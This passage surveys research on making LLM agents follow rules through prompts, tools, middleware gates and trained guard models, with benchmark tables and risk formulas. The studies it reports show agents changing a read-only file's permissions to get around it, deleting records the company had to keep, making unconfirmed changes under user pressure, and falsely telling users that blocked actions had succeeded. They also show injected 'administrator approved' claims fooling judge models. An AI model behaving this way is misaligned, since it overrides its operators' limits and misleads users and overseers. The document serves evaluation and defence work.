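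Unbounded data is the easiest of the four to handle. The assistant may pay any number of recipients, so the monitor needs a separate running total for each one and cannot list all its possible states in advance. This causes no problem while the monitor runs, but it makes the rules harder to test beforehand. A rule that can never block anything probably contains a mistake, so a developer may want a program that detects such rules. Ray proves that no program can do this for every rule in a language with two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero. A program can do it for a simpler language in which totals only rise and rules compare them with fixed limits. That language can still express spending caps, identity checks before access and bans after permission is withdrawn, so it would cover the shop's monthly limit.

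Fallible predicates cause more trouble because developers must trade false blocks against missed violations. A judge model typically scores each action, and the gate blocks actions that score above a threshold the developer sets. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate actions. The information available about an action limits how low the rate of false blocks can be at each rate of missed violations. Combining judges or adding more software cannot lower that limit without new information.

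Ray measured this trade-off on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Of these, 97 were ordinary tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. He set the thresholds with a statistical method that guarantees the average rate of missed violations won't exceed a chosen maximum. With the maximum at 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. With the maximum at 5%, the method set thresholds that made all 23 judges block everything.

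The 5% result is mostly due to the small sample. The method used half of the attacks to set the threshold, and 17 or 18 examples are too few to guarantee a 5% rate for any judge. The judges also saw the instructions without the surrounding conversation. In a separate test, they had to distinguish pairs of identical tool calls, where the instruction came from the user in one case and from an untrusted tool result in the other. A judge that sees only the call can do no better than chance. Given the context, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the pair correctly 96.7% of the time, but the context barely helped a model with 3 billion, which was correct 56.1% of the time.

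Attackers can also write text to influence the judge. When Ray added a short claim that an administrator had approved the action in advance, the share of missed attacks rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The claim would not have changed the result of an exact check on the recipient's address.

A refusal changes what the agent does next, so a judge's scores on recorded actions don't fully predict how a gate will perform. In 389 pairs of runs with and without a gate, the stricter of two gates stopped 34 attacks that had otherwise succeeded, but 5 attacks succeeded only when the gate was present. The more lenient gate stopped 29 attacks, but 22 succeeded only when it was present. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of these cases. In a larger test, the stricter gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it also blocked 78% of the agent's calls.

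Developers can often rely less on a fallible judge by choosing a stricter rule that code can check. For example, the assistant could refuse every email to a recipient outside the approved list, whether or not the text contains personal data. This would block some harmless emails, but no wording in the text could get around it.

### Rules that depend on the conversation

Rules about consent may have no such substitute, because the booking call looks the same whether or not the customer said "yes". A check based only on the call gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

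Kang and colleagues express this loss as a formula. Let H be the history of the conversation, a the proposed call, and p(H, a) the probability that the call complies with the policy. If one scores a check by its squared error, the best check that sees only the call is worse than the best one that also sees the history by

E[Var(p(H, a) | a)].

This is the average amount by which the correct answer varies among histories that lead to the same call. If customers had clearly agreed in half of the cases and clearly not agreed in the other half, the check with the history would make no error, while the check without it would have an average squared error of 0.25, however much computing power it used.

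The PolicyGuard system uses a second model as a verifier in middleware. Before each call that changes data, the verifier reads the policy, a checklist for the tool and the conversation so far. It marks each requirement as met or not met, and allows or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent a short message naming what is missing, such as an offer of travel insurance.

The researchers compared it with ToolGuard, which generates checks in ordinary code that cannot read the dialogue. The table shows pass^4, the share of the 50 airline tasks that the agent solved in all four attempts. In each case the verifier was the same model as the agent.

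| Agent | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The gains for individual models are uncertain, but the combined results for all three support an improvement. ToolGuard's losses came from blocking legitimate changes. Of the 26 tasks that required a change to a booking, Sonnet solved 13 in all four attempts when it had no check, 5 with ToolGuard and 15 with PolicyGuard.

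To test whether the dialogue mattered, the researchers removed it from the input of a simpler verifier that had the policy but no checklist. On tasks that required a change, GPT 5.4 succeeded in 26% of runs with the dialogue and in none of 104 runs without it, because nothing in the verifier's input showed that any customer had agreed. The agent still did well on tasks where it should refuse, so counting only violations would not have revealed the drop in success.

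A separate verifier also worked better than self-criticism. When GPT 5.4 reviewed each of its own calls using the same policy and checklist, its pass^4 was 50%, compared with 58% for PolicyGuard.

The verifier is still a model, and it can be deceived. GPT 5.4 with PolicyGuard succeeded in all four attempts on all 24 tasks that called for a refusal. When the customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request, it did so on 21 tasks, and the agent alone did so on 18. PolicyGuard also checks only calls that change data, so an agent can promise a refund without triggering a check. In the benchmark's shop and telecom domains, which have 114 tasks each, PolicyGuard raised the number of tasks solved in all four attempts by only one per domain.

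The shop could use a verifier like this if it wanted customers to agree to a partial refund before the agent pays it. The refund tool should still check the amount, because comparing two numbers doesn't require a model that reads the conversation.

### Assigning repairs to levels

Developers usually decide where to put a rule after something has gone wrong. CUGA has five places for rules. Three are in middleware, which can block a request before the agent sees it, require a person to approve a tool call, or reformat the final answer. The other two, playbooks and additions to tool descriptions, only change what the model reads.

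Shlomov and colleagues tested CUGA on 26 business tasks with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. It solved 46.2% without any policies, 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five. A policy on the limits of the agent's job made it decline questions that it had previously tried to answer with unrelated tools. Warnings in tool descriptions led it away from unreliable services, and a playbook corrected counting errors. These policies address failures on the same 26 tasks, so they may help less on new ones.

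*Beyond Prompts* (Zhao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, Airbnb's system for automatically deciding where to fix an agent's failures. PRISM runs the agent on a set of tasks, then has a model group the failures by cause and assign each group's repair to the prompt, middleware or both. Other model calls write the edits, and PRISM keeps the versions that do best on a second set of tasks. The middleware edits can only correct a malformed argument, return an error so that the agent tries again, or block a call until the agent has completed an earlier step.

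The agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows the average gain in percentage points on tasks that PRISM had not used in its search. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether an agent makes correct tool calls over several rounds. Its score counts single attempts, while the scores for the two τ²-bench domains are pass^4.

| Benchmark | Prompt edits only | Prompt and middleware edits | Both, with no limits on middleware edits |
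|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 5.8 | 14.2 | 6.5 |
| τ²-Retail | 1.8 | 14.9 | 4.7 |
| τ²-Telecom | 6.8 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

On BFCL, many failures were errors in how the tool call was written. For example, the model would call an argument "expression" when the tool required "math_expression". Middleware could rename the argument every time, while a prompt could only make the error less common.

In the Retail domain, agents sometimes confused two orders from the same customer and tried to change an item in the wrong one. The tool already rejected such calls, but its error message was so vague that the agent often repeated them. PRISM's middleware uses the agent's earlier lookups to keep a list of which items belong to which order, and its error message names the correct order. This repair improves the explanation without enforcing anything new, which may be why middleware helped here although Reddy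 and colleagues' gates did not help on the benchmark's shop tasks. A better error message in the tool itself might have achieved the same.

The main Telecom repair was a checklist in the prompt for deciding when to continue troubleshooting and when to hand the customer to a person. The agent already knew how to use the tools. PRISM added no middleware, so middleware cannot explain the difference between 6.8 and 10.1 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the two searches taking different paths.

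The Telecom scores also need some caution because, for these two results, the researchers combined one original trial per task with three that they ran later, outside the benchmark's own pass^4 procedure. The version without limits on middleware used the standard procedure, so its 0.7 points are not strictly comparable with the other two numbers.

Without the limits on middleware edits, the gain on Retail fell from 14.9 to 4.7 points. Unrestricted edits can change what a tool call means, and many changes in this domain can be made only once, so a faulty edit may ruin a task the agent would have solved. Assigning each group of failures to a level was about as important, since the Retail gain was 5.4 points when PRISM grouped the failures without assigning them.

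All of these scores measure completed tasks, and many of the repairs correct mistakes that break no rule. The benefit also varied with the model in another series of runs on Retail, where PRISM raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 21.3 points and the larger GPT-5.4's by only 3.4, which could be due to chance. On BFCL, both models' scores rose by about 12 points.

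## How reliably each level constrains behaviour

The case for moving rules out of the prompt and into code usually rests on three premises:

1. Whether a model follows an instruction is a matter of probability.
2. Some rules tolerate no violation.
3. A check outside the model works whether or not the model obeys.

Rules that must never be broken therefore need a check outside the model. Baracaldo similarly concludes that developers should not rely on prompts "when there is a route to enforce through hard mechanisms". The reasoning is valid, but how much it matters in practice depends on how often current models break rules, how much harm the violations do and how well real checks work.

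### How often recent models break a rule

No instruction can bring the probability of a tool call down to zero, so the first premise is mathematically true in its weakest form. It matters only if violations are frequent enough to notice, and their rates differ enormously between models.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) continued 100 real programming sessions from a midpoint, with a second model playing the user and writing the tool results. The agent needed to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. Without a rule about such files, all three models tested got around the protection in 87% to 94% of runs, for example by changing the file's permissions. This was not clearly disobedience, since the file might have been read-only by mistake. When a project rule prohibited editing read-only files or changing their permissions,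 GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never broke it, but Kimi K3 did in 13 of 100 runs. In one of those runs, Kimi K3 called the rule a hard constraint and then looked for a way around it.

Either of the two models with no violations could still have a true violation rate of up to about 3%. If a model breaks a rule with probability p, its chance of completing 100 independent runs without a violation is (1 − p)^100, which is still 5% when p is about 3%.

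Where an agent reads a rule also affects how reliably it follows it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 office scenarios in which an agent can finish the job only by breaking a rule. In one version the user states the rule, and in another it appears in an internal document that the task points to. The table shows the average share of runs with a violation for 12 open models, including gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3.

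| | Rule in the user's instruction | Rule in an internal document |
|---|---|---|
| No added pressure to finish | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| Harness pushes the agent to finish | 8.5% | 43.6% |

The averages combine two very different groups of models. Without added pressure, six models broke the documented rules in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. With pressure, the rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. The agents had rarely overlooked the rule they broke. In 98.3% of the violations of documented rules under pressure, the rule was in the agent's context before it first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 sampled violations of this kind, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning.

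Adding an instruction to the prompt can prevent some of these violations. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested an instruction to keep notes on the basis for each decision, in a smaller experiment with tasks that also could not be finished within the rules. Violations fell from 51.4% to 35.4% across three models, but gpt-oss-20b stayed at 54.2% even though it wrote the notes every time.

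A rule can also drop out of the context when the harness summarises a long conversation. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents stayed within their limits when the summary kept the constraints and usually exceeded them when it did not. Summarisation does not affect a check in middleware, because the check's code is not part of the context.

Evidence on the newest models is thinner. In October 2026, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues ran 19 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 41 business tasks for *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026). Only 13 of 2,304 runs contained an action that a stated policy forbade, but few of the tasks invited such an action. Almost all of the 13 were attempts to delete records that the company had to keep, and they came from a single task. The models ran that task 57 times in total and broke the policy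 in roughly one run in five. A language model played the user and pressed the agent over several turns.

User pressure also made a large difference in *Concordat* (2026). Its agents had to get a customer's confirmation before changing anything. With cooperative customers, an agent running on Claude Haiku followed this rule in all 50 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 followed it in the 20 tasks it completed. When customers became impatient, the Haiku agent made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs, and an agent on gpt-4.1 did so in 13 of 50. A version that enforced the confirmation never made an unconfirmed change.

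The first premise therefore holds, but prompting has no single violation rate. The rate depends on the model, the position of the rule and the user's behaviour, so a good result for one combination is weak evidence about another.

### How small rates add up

If an agent has n independent chances to break a rule, and breaks it each time with probability p, the probability of at least one violation is

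1 − (1 − p)^n.

With a violation rate of 1% and 100 chances, this is 63%. With 500 chances it is over 99%.

The formula assumes that violations are independent. Data from Zhang and colleagues allow a rough test of this. They gave agents explicit orders not to take certain steps, with an average of between five and six orders per session. Qwen3-235B obeyed 94.8% of these orders. If its failures had been independent, it would have disobeyed at least once in about 26% of sessions, but it did so in 17%. Qwen3.6-35B obeyed 85.4%, which predicts at least one failure in about 59% of sessions, but the actual figure was 29%. Failures were concentrated in some sessions, so more sessions had none than the formula predicts. The expected number of violations is n·p whether or not they are independent.

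*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) found that earlier correct actions in the context made later violations more likely in several small models, including Nemotron-3.5 and Qwen3.5-4B. A short test may therefore underestimate the violation rate in a long session. Fraud breaks the independence assumption more severely, because a customer who finds a message that works can send it again or share it with others.

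Whether a 63% chance is acceptable depends on how much harm a violation does. Suppose the shop's agent overpays 1% of 10,000 customers by 20 dollars each. The shop loses 2,000 dollars, which it might reasonably accept, as it accepts some mistakes by its staff. But if an agent deletes records that a court has ordered the company to keep, nobody can reverse it, and a single case may cause serious trouble.

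The second premise is more defensible if it means that, for some rules, the acceptable violation rate is lower than anyone can show a prompt to achieve. Taken literally, it is too strong, because every check can have a bug, and a shop that could accept no violations at all could not run an agent. To be 95% confident that a violation rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p independent trials without a violation. For a limit of one in 10,000, this means about 30,000 conversations without a violation for each version of the model and prompt. By contrast, a programmer needs only a few minutes to read the code that takes the refund amount from the order.

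### Hiding forbidden tools

The third premise is easiest to examine with a simple rule about which tools an agent may use. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, published in May 2026, Rohith Uppala assembled a registry of 507 tools and labelled each with a domain, such as payments or analytics. He wrote 200 adversarial tasks that try to get an agent from one domain to use a tool from another. Some request the forbidden action directly or only imply it, while others claim special authority or begin with a harmless request.

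Each model ran under three conditions: with the tools of both domains and no guidance, with the same tools and a prompt that listed the permitted ones and forbade the rest, and with only the permitted tools. The table shows how often each model chose an unauthorized tool.

| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Forbidden tools filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
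| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |

Qwen made the fewest unauthorized choices without guidance but by far the most with the allowlist. Claims of authority were the most effective approach against Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and in 22% with the allowlist.

The zeros in the last column follow from the design. A proxy (a gateway in front of the tool servers) compares the agent's role with the label on each tool and shows the model only the tools that match. If the model still calls a forbidden tool, because it invented the name or copied it from planted text, the proxy checks the role again and rejects the call. These checks don't depend on the model's behaviour, so the zeros would hold for any model unless a label were wrong, someone forged the agent's credentials, or the agent had a way around the proxy.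 The zeros cover only the choice of tool, so an agent that is allowed to use the refund tool can still refund the wrong order.

The allowlist figures are less general. All three models are small by current standards, and Uppala tried only one prompt. The models also had to choose a tool, so they could not decline. In a second experiment, they could answer without one. Given 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy, Haiku called no tool in 99% of cases, both with the allowlist and with filtering. These requests were not the adversarial tasks from the first experiment, but the result suggests that the forced choice may have inflated Haiku's 11.5%.

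Filtering improved the other two models' behaviour on these impossible requests, but it still wasn't good. Llama correctly called no tool in 13% of cases with the allowlist and 29% with filtering. For Qwen, the figures were 35% and 86%. Even with the forbidden tools removed, Llama called a permitted tool in 71% of cases, although none could do the job.

Llama succeeded on 77.9% of 140 legitimate requests with the allowlist and 82.1% with filtering. Qwen's success rate fell from 60.7% with the allowlist to 48.6% with filtering, while Haiku's barely changed, from 19.3% to 18.6%. The proxy never refused a permitted call. Uppala attributes the differences to the shorter list of tools, which changed what the models chose.

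### The same record with four degrees of control

Filtering works for rules that depend only on the agent's role. Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) studied rules that depend on a task's progress. They kept the task, rules and model the same and changed only how strongly the record of progress affected the agent.

In the main experiment, an agent manages a purchasing project with steps such as requesting quotes and selecting a vendor. Over 44 messages, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and changes the requirements of others. The agent must carry out each step once, when its prerequisites are complete. It must refuse steps that are blocked or cancelled, and steps already done unless the user explicitly orders a repeat. To carry out a step, the agent writes a line with the step's code and the current work order number, so a program can score everything without a judge. An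 episode succeeds only if the agent handles every step correctly.

In the simplest version, the agent has only its instructions and the conversation. In the next, every message also comes with an accurate checklist of which steps are done, blocked or cancelled. In the third, a program works out what the record implies for the current request and adds a directive, such as "already done". In the last, the program also does not book any step that breaks the rules.

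The table shows the share of successful episodes for ten-step projects. Each figure is based on 128 episodes. "Reasoning" means the model wrote out its thoughts before each reply.

| What the agent gets | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Accurate checklist | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Directives | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
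| Directives and enforcement | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

One episode shows why the checklist helped so little. The user mentioned a finished step again, giving a new work order number but not asking to redo the step. Qwen3-235B, with reasoning turned off, replied that the checklist already marked the step as done, then repeated it. When given a directive, it confirmed the earlier work and did nothing more.

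Directives work only as well as the model obeys them. In its episodes without reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro obeyed all 180 directives not to carry out a step, so enforcement could add almost nothing for that model. With enforcement, the success rate barely varied between models, as the third premise predicts.

Reasoning narrowed the gaps considerably. With it, Qwen3-235B did not do significantly better with enforcement than with directives alone. The wording of the instructions also mattered. The figures above come from instructions stating that the agent performs each step once. Without this sentence, and with a slightly different schedule of requests, the reasoning model succeeded in only 0.29 of episodes from the conversation alone, compared with 0.80. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning improved from 16 to 32 successes in 32 episodes when the researchers added the sentence without changing the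 schedule. For a strong model and a clear rule, a prompt can therefore match enforcement, at least over 32 episodes, though 32 successes without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9%.

Part of enforcement's lead also comes from the scoring. The main score counted a step as carried out if the model quoted its code and work order, even while declining to do it. Such lines did no harm under enforcement because the program refused to book them. With a more lenient score, the difference between directives and enforcement was no longer statistically significant for Qwen3-235B.

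The next experiment used the airline tasks of τ²-bench to compare three ways of giving the agent the same set of rules, which the model had compiled from the written policy. Qwen3-235B ran each of the 50 tasks twice without reasoning, always with the full policy in its prompt.

| How the rules reached the agent | Success rate | Rule-breaking changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.39 | 26 |
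| Relevant facts and rules shown with tool results | 0.52 | 4 |
| First attempt refused, identical repeat allowed | 0.49 | 8 |
| Every attempt refused | 0.54 | 0 |

The three additions differ clearly in violations but not in success rate. When the agent could override a refusal by repeating the call, it sometimes did, usually because the customer kept pressing, so this kind of refusal does not reliably stop the agent.

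Full enforcement also left many mistakes. The share of runs with a wrongful change fell from 54% to 35%, and the remaining wrongful changes involved errors such as choosing the wrong flight, which eligibility rules cannot detect. With Qwen3.6-35B, only 7 of 200 runs contained a violation that the rules could catch, and the success rate barely changed, from 0.73 without the gate to 0.755 with it. As with Reddy and colleagues' airline gates, the benefit depended on how often the agent attempted something forbidden.

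### When the check is wrong

A check that works whether or not the model obeys still needs accurate information. Zhang and colleagues added random errors to the program's record of the project, with Qwen3-235B as the agent. With slightly less than one error per episode on average, the success rate under enforcement fell from 0.98 to 0.72. It was 0.41 with two errors and 0.06 with six or seven. In 12 episodes the only error was a step falsely marked as done, and all 12 failed. Usually the agent followed the mistaken directive and skipped the step, so the program did not have to refuse anything.

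The program also has to work out which step the user means. When another model reworded the user's requests, the program identified the right step in about 97.6% of cases, down from 100%. This lowered the success rate from 100% to 78% with enforcement and from 92% to 58% with directives alone. Success rates did not change significantly in the two versions without a program to interpret requests. Interpretation errors therefore do more harm when the agent follows the program's directives closely or a strict check enforces them.

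Enforcement harmed performance on PM-Bench, which simulates a week in which an agent must carry out planned tasks at the right moment. The cue for a task may be a phrase in the day's events, and recognising it requires judgement. The score, Set-F1, penalises both missed and unnecessary actions. Qwen3-235B scored 0.67 from the conversation alone, 0.77 with a list of its plans and their cues, and between 0.70 and 0.72 with directives or enforcement. Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.63 from the conversation alone and 0.72 with the list. Its score fell to 0.55 when a gate blocked every action that a second call to the same model had not recognised as due. The gate blocked about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were correct.

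Where a check gets its facts therefore matters as much as its logic. The gate in *NOMOS* accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own statements.

A proof can rule out some errors in a check's logic. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each tool call against rules written in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, and includes a proof that the check's decisions always match the formal definition of the rules. On τ²-bench, agents running on five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the check and none with it. As with tool filtering, the zero follows from the design, because the same Lean rules are used to define violations and to block them. The proof doesn't cover the translation of the airline's written policy into Lean, so a mistake there could make the check enforce the wrong rule.

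Blocking an action does not stop the agent from describing it falsely. The harness in Sadon and colleagues' benchmark prevented every change to the company's data, and in most tasks it notified the model of this. Yet 290 of the 2,304 runs, including at least one from each of the 19 models, contained a false claim about an action or a record. Typically, the model told a customer or colleague that the change had gone through.

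The timing of a refusal notice can affect whether the user sees that a step was refused. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-35B was told of a refusal only with the next message, and 70 of its 86 refused steps looked finished to the user. When the program reported the refusal before the model wrote its reply, the step looked finished in none of 89 cases.

### A prompt, a reviewer and a boundary

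Rules about confidential data raise another problem because a model cannot forget what a tool has already returned. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 71 tasks on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, which track work and support requests. The researchers work at Redpanda, a data company that runs a production version of the software they evaluated.

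The software is middleware that controls both tool calls and their results. It can refuse a call or narrow its query, and it can remove records, delete fields or mask text in the result before passing it to the model. The owner of the data sets the maximum access, and rules for a particular agent can only reduce it.

The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The prompt contained six rules about handling data. A run failed if protected data entered the agent's context, if an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or if a forbidden change went through. The table gives the rates for the four models combined.

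| | No rules | Rules in prompt | Rules in prompt, plus boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |

With each group of related tasks weighted equally, the boundary reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points compared with the prompt alone (95% interval 27.7 to 54.9).

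The top row makes the prompt look less effective than it was. If a tool returns a whole record, the protected fields enter the context regardless of the model's instructions, and the model can prevent this only by not calling the tool. The model has more control over what it writes, and the prompt's rules cut exact disclosures in its writing from 27.5% to 3.7%. The rules were much less effective against forbidden changes, which the model also controls.

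Another test used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a reviewer that read every message from the Sonnet 4.6 agent and could replace any of them. The failure rate was 58.6%, compared with 0.0% for the same agent with the boundary. The reviewer saw only the agent's messages, after the data had reached the model and any changes had been made, so a better reviewer in the same position would have had the same problem.

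The boundary also made failures rare under attack. On 20 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an adversary that could adapt its requests over up to 15 turns. It caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs (74.9%) with the prompt alone and in 2 of 227 (0.9%) with the boundary.

Agents can still reveal protected information after a field is removed. Across all 1,065 runs with the full boundary, four answers contained a protected email address that no tool had returned. The agents had worked it out from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another run, an agent filtered records by the hidden email field and reported how many matched, which revealed part of the answer. The automatic measure did not count this run as a failure.

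The researchers chose tasks on which the policy should act, so these rates do not describe ordinary office work. Only five of the 71 tasks should have passed through the boundary unchanged. The share of runs in which the agent did the requested job fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, partly because some requests were for forbidden actions. The researchers found a fault in their simulated systems that affected 116 runs. Excluding those runs changed the main estimate only slightly, to 40.5 points.

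### A model trained to check calls

Enforcing a policy at the boundary requires rules in code, but Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentPolicyForge* that many companies have written policies and no matching code. They therefore trained a guard, a separate model that reads a policy in ordinary language and decides whether a proposed call may run.

To get realistic training examples, the researchers had one model write requests designed to lead to either permitted or forbidden tool calls. An agent that had not seen the policy responded to these requests with tool calls, which the researchers ran in resettable test environments. A second model used the policy and the result to label each call as compliant or not. The researchers kept only the cases that an automatic rule check could also decide. They trained the guard, Qwen3-14B, on a balanced set and repeated the process ten times,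 adding request strategies that had got past it.

Every forbidden call in the tests used a tool that the agent was allowed to use, so the guard had to examine the arguments or the stored data. The tests included rules on spending limits, access to other people's records and approval by two people. The table shows results for new environments similar to those used in training.

| Who applied the policy | Violation episodes with a forbidden call executed | Legitimate episodes refused or blocked |
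|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Claude Sonnet 5 agent without the policy) | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Guard: GPT-6-luna | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Guard: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Guard: Qwen3-14B before training | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Guard: Qwen3-14B after training | 8.2% | 7.5% |

A second model can be a worse judge than the agent itself. GPT-6-luna let through more violations than Sonnet 5 did when checking its own actions, and it also blocked more legitimate requests. Training Qwen3-14B cut the violations it missed by more than half but doubled its false blocks. In less familiar environments, the trained guard missed 7.9% of violations, while the prompted agent missed 13.2%.

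All the guards judged calls from an agent that had not been given the policy, so the experiment did not test how well a prompt and a guard work together. If their failures were independent, about 1.2% of violations would get past both (14.8% × 8.2%). The real figure is likely to be higher, because many of the same cases are probably hard for both.

The trained guard's 8.2% is still well above the 0% of the coded checks. Shang and colleagues did not compare the guard with complete code for the same rules, and they note that a developer who has such code can use it directly. A guard therefore makes sense mainly for a long written policy that nobody has translated into code.

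### What an imperfect check leaves over

A check can fail by missing a violation or by never seeing it. Let c be its coverage of forbidden attempts and m the share of the covered attempts that it misses. The share that succeeds is

(1 − c) + c·m.

If a check covers 98% of attempts and misses 1% of those, about 3% of all attempts get through (0.02 + 0.0098). Two-thirds of these never reach the check, so even a perfect check with the same coverage would let 2% through. With the trained guard's miss rate of 8.2%, about 10% would get through, and improving the guard would then matter more than extending its coverage.

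The overall risk is the rate of attempted violations multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed. If an agent attempts a violation at 1% of its opportunities and 3% of attempts succeed, the rate is 0.03% per opportunity. Over 100 independent opportunities, the probability of at least one violation is about 3%, compared with 63% if every attempt succeeded. Over 10,000 opportunities it is about 95%, so a busy shop should still expect a few violations.

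A boundary has to cover every route to the harm, as Millstone and colleagues found when they added controls in stages with Sonnet 4.6. Limiting which records the agent could reach protected 46.7% of runs. Removing sensitive fields as well raised this to 69.4%. Masking other fields and blocking forbidden edits raised it to 88.6%, and searching the remaining text for secrets such as passwords raised it to 100%.

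The formula also assumes that the agent is no more likely to attempt a violation on a route the check does not cover than on one it does. That may be reasonable for honest mistakes, but someone trying to defraud the shop will look for the uncovered 2% of routes, and once they find one, the check will stop none of their attempts.

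## What each level costs in flexibility and task success

A control that prevents violations usually reduces flexibility, which can mean three things. Range is the variety of tasks the agent can still finish. Recovery is its ability to find a permitted way forward after a refusal. Ease of change is how easily a developer can alter a rule and confirm that the new version works as intended. A control can preserve one kind of flexibility while reducing another. For example, the refund tool without an amount argument is simple for an agent to use, but it needs new code before it can refund half an order.

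| Level | Range | Recovery | Ease of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | High. The model can apply a rule to cases its author did not foresee. | High. No software refuses anything, and a model that declines can offer an alternative. | High for the edit itself, low for knowing its effect. |
| Tool | Low to medium. The agent can do only what the functions and their arguments allow. | High if the error message names a permitted alternative, otherwise low. | Low. A programmer has to change every tool involved and cannot edit another company's. |
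| Middleware | Medium to high. The tools stay as they are, but each false block removes a permitted action. | Medium. It depends on the message and on whether the layer ends the run. | Medium. The rule is in one place and easy to test, but someone has to write it as code. |

These ratings are rough, and a badly written rule can do worse at any level.

### A library agent built five ways

One developer compared several controls on the same task in Strands Agents' *How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed*. Strands is a toolkit from Amazon Web Services. The developer built a chatbot that renews library books, with tools for finding the user's card number, listing borrowed books, checking whether the library has recalled a book, renewing it and sending a confirmation. The agent had four rules:

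1. Check the book's status and get the card number before renewing, and send a confirmation afterwards.
2. Renew for at most 30 days.
3. Use the user's real card number.
4. Keep a positive and encouraging tone.

The first version of the agent had no rules in its prompt, the second had a short summary of them, and the third had a detailed, step-by-step written procedure. The fourth used steering hooks, middleware functions that can send a tool call or a reply back to the model with feedback. It also had a policy engine at a gateway to enforce the 30-day limit. The fifth was a fixed workflow with a separate agent for each step. Each version was run 600 times, 100 for each of six scenarios.

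| | No rules | Simple instructions | Written procedure | Hooks and policy engine | Fixed workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary renewal | 0% | 87% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| User asks for 90 days | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Recalled book | 0% | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| User gives wrong card number | 0% | 57% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| User asks for rudeness | 0% | 64% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
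| Question about borrowed books | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| All runs | 15.7% | 82.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 80.8% |
| Average input tokens | 1,870 | 2,329 | 9,879 | 3,346 | 3,116 |
| Average output tokens | 401 | 430 | 459 | 598 | 1,125 |

The fixed workflow handled the narrowest range of requests. It almost never answered a simple question about borrowed books, because its steps only led to a renewal, but it passed 96.6% of runs in the other five scenarios. An extra step that sorts requests by type would fix this failure, but a user might also combine a question and a renewal in one request, such as "What books do I have? Renew all of them."

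With simple instructions, the agent failed mostly by omitting steps. It skipped the status check in 43% of its 105 failed runs and the confirmation in 40%. Users rarely talked it into breaking a rule. It used a wrong card number in 6% of the adversarial cases and adopted a rude tone in 3%.

The written procedure failed once in 600 runs and the hooks never did. A difference of one run is not evidence that the hooks are more reliable, and their true failure rate could be as high as about 0.5%. The difference in cost is clearer. The written procedure used about three times as many input tokens as the hooks. Output tokens often cost three to four times as much as input tokens. If they cost four times as much, the written procedure costs about twice as much per run as the hooks, and the simple instructions cost about 30% less than the hooks.

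The developer tested the company's own product on a small task, using hooks written for the same four rules that the test measured. The post also leaves out which model the agent used and whether the token counts include the second model that judges tone.

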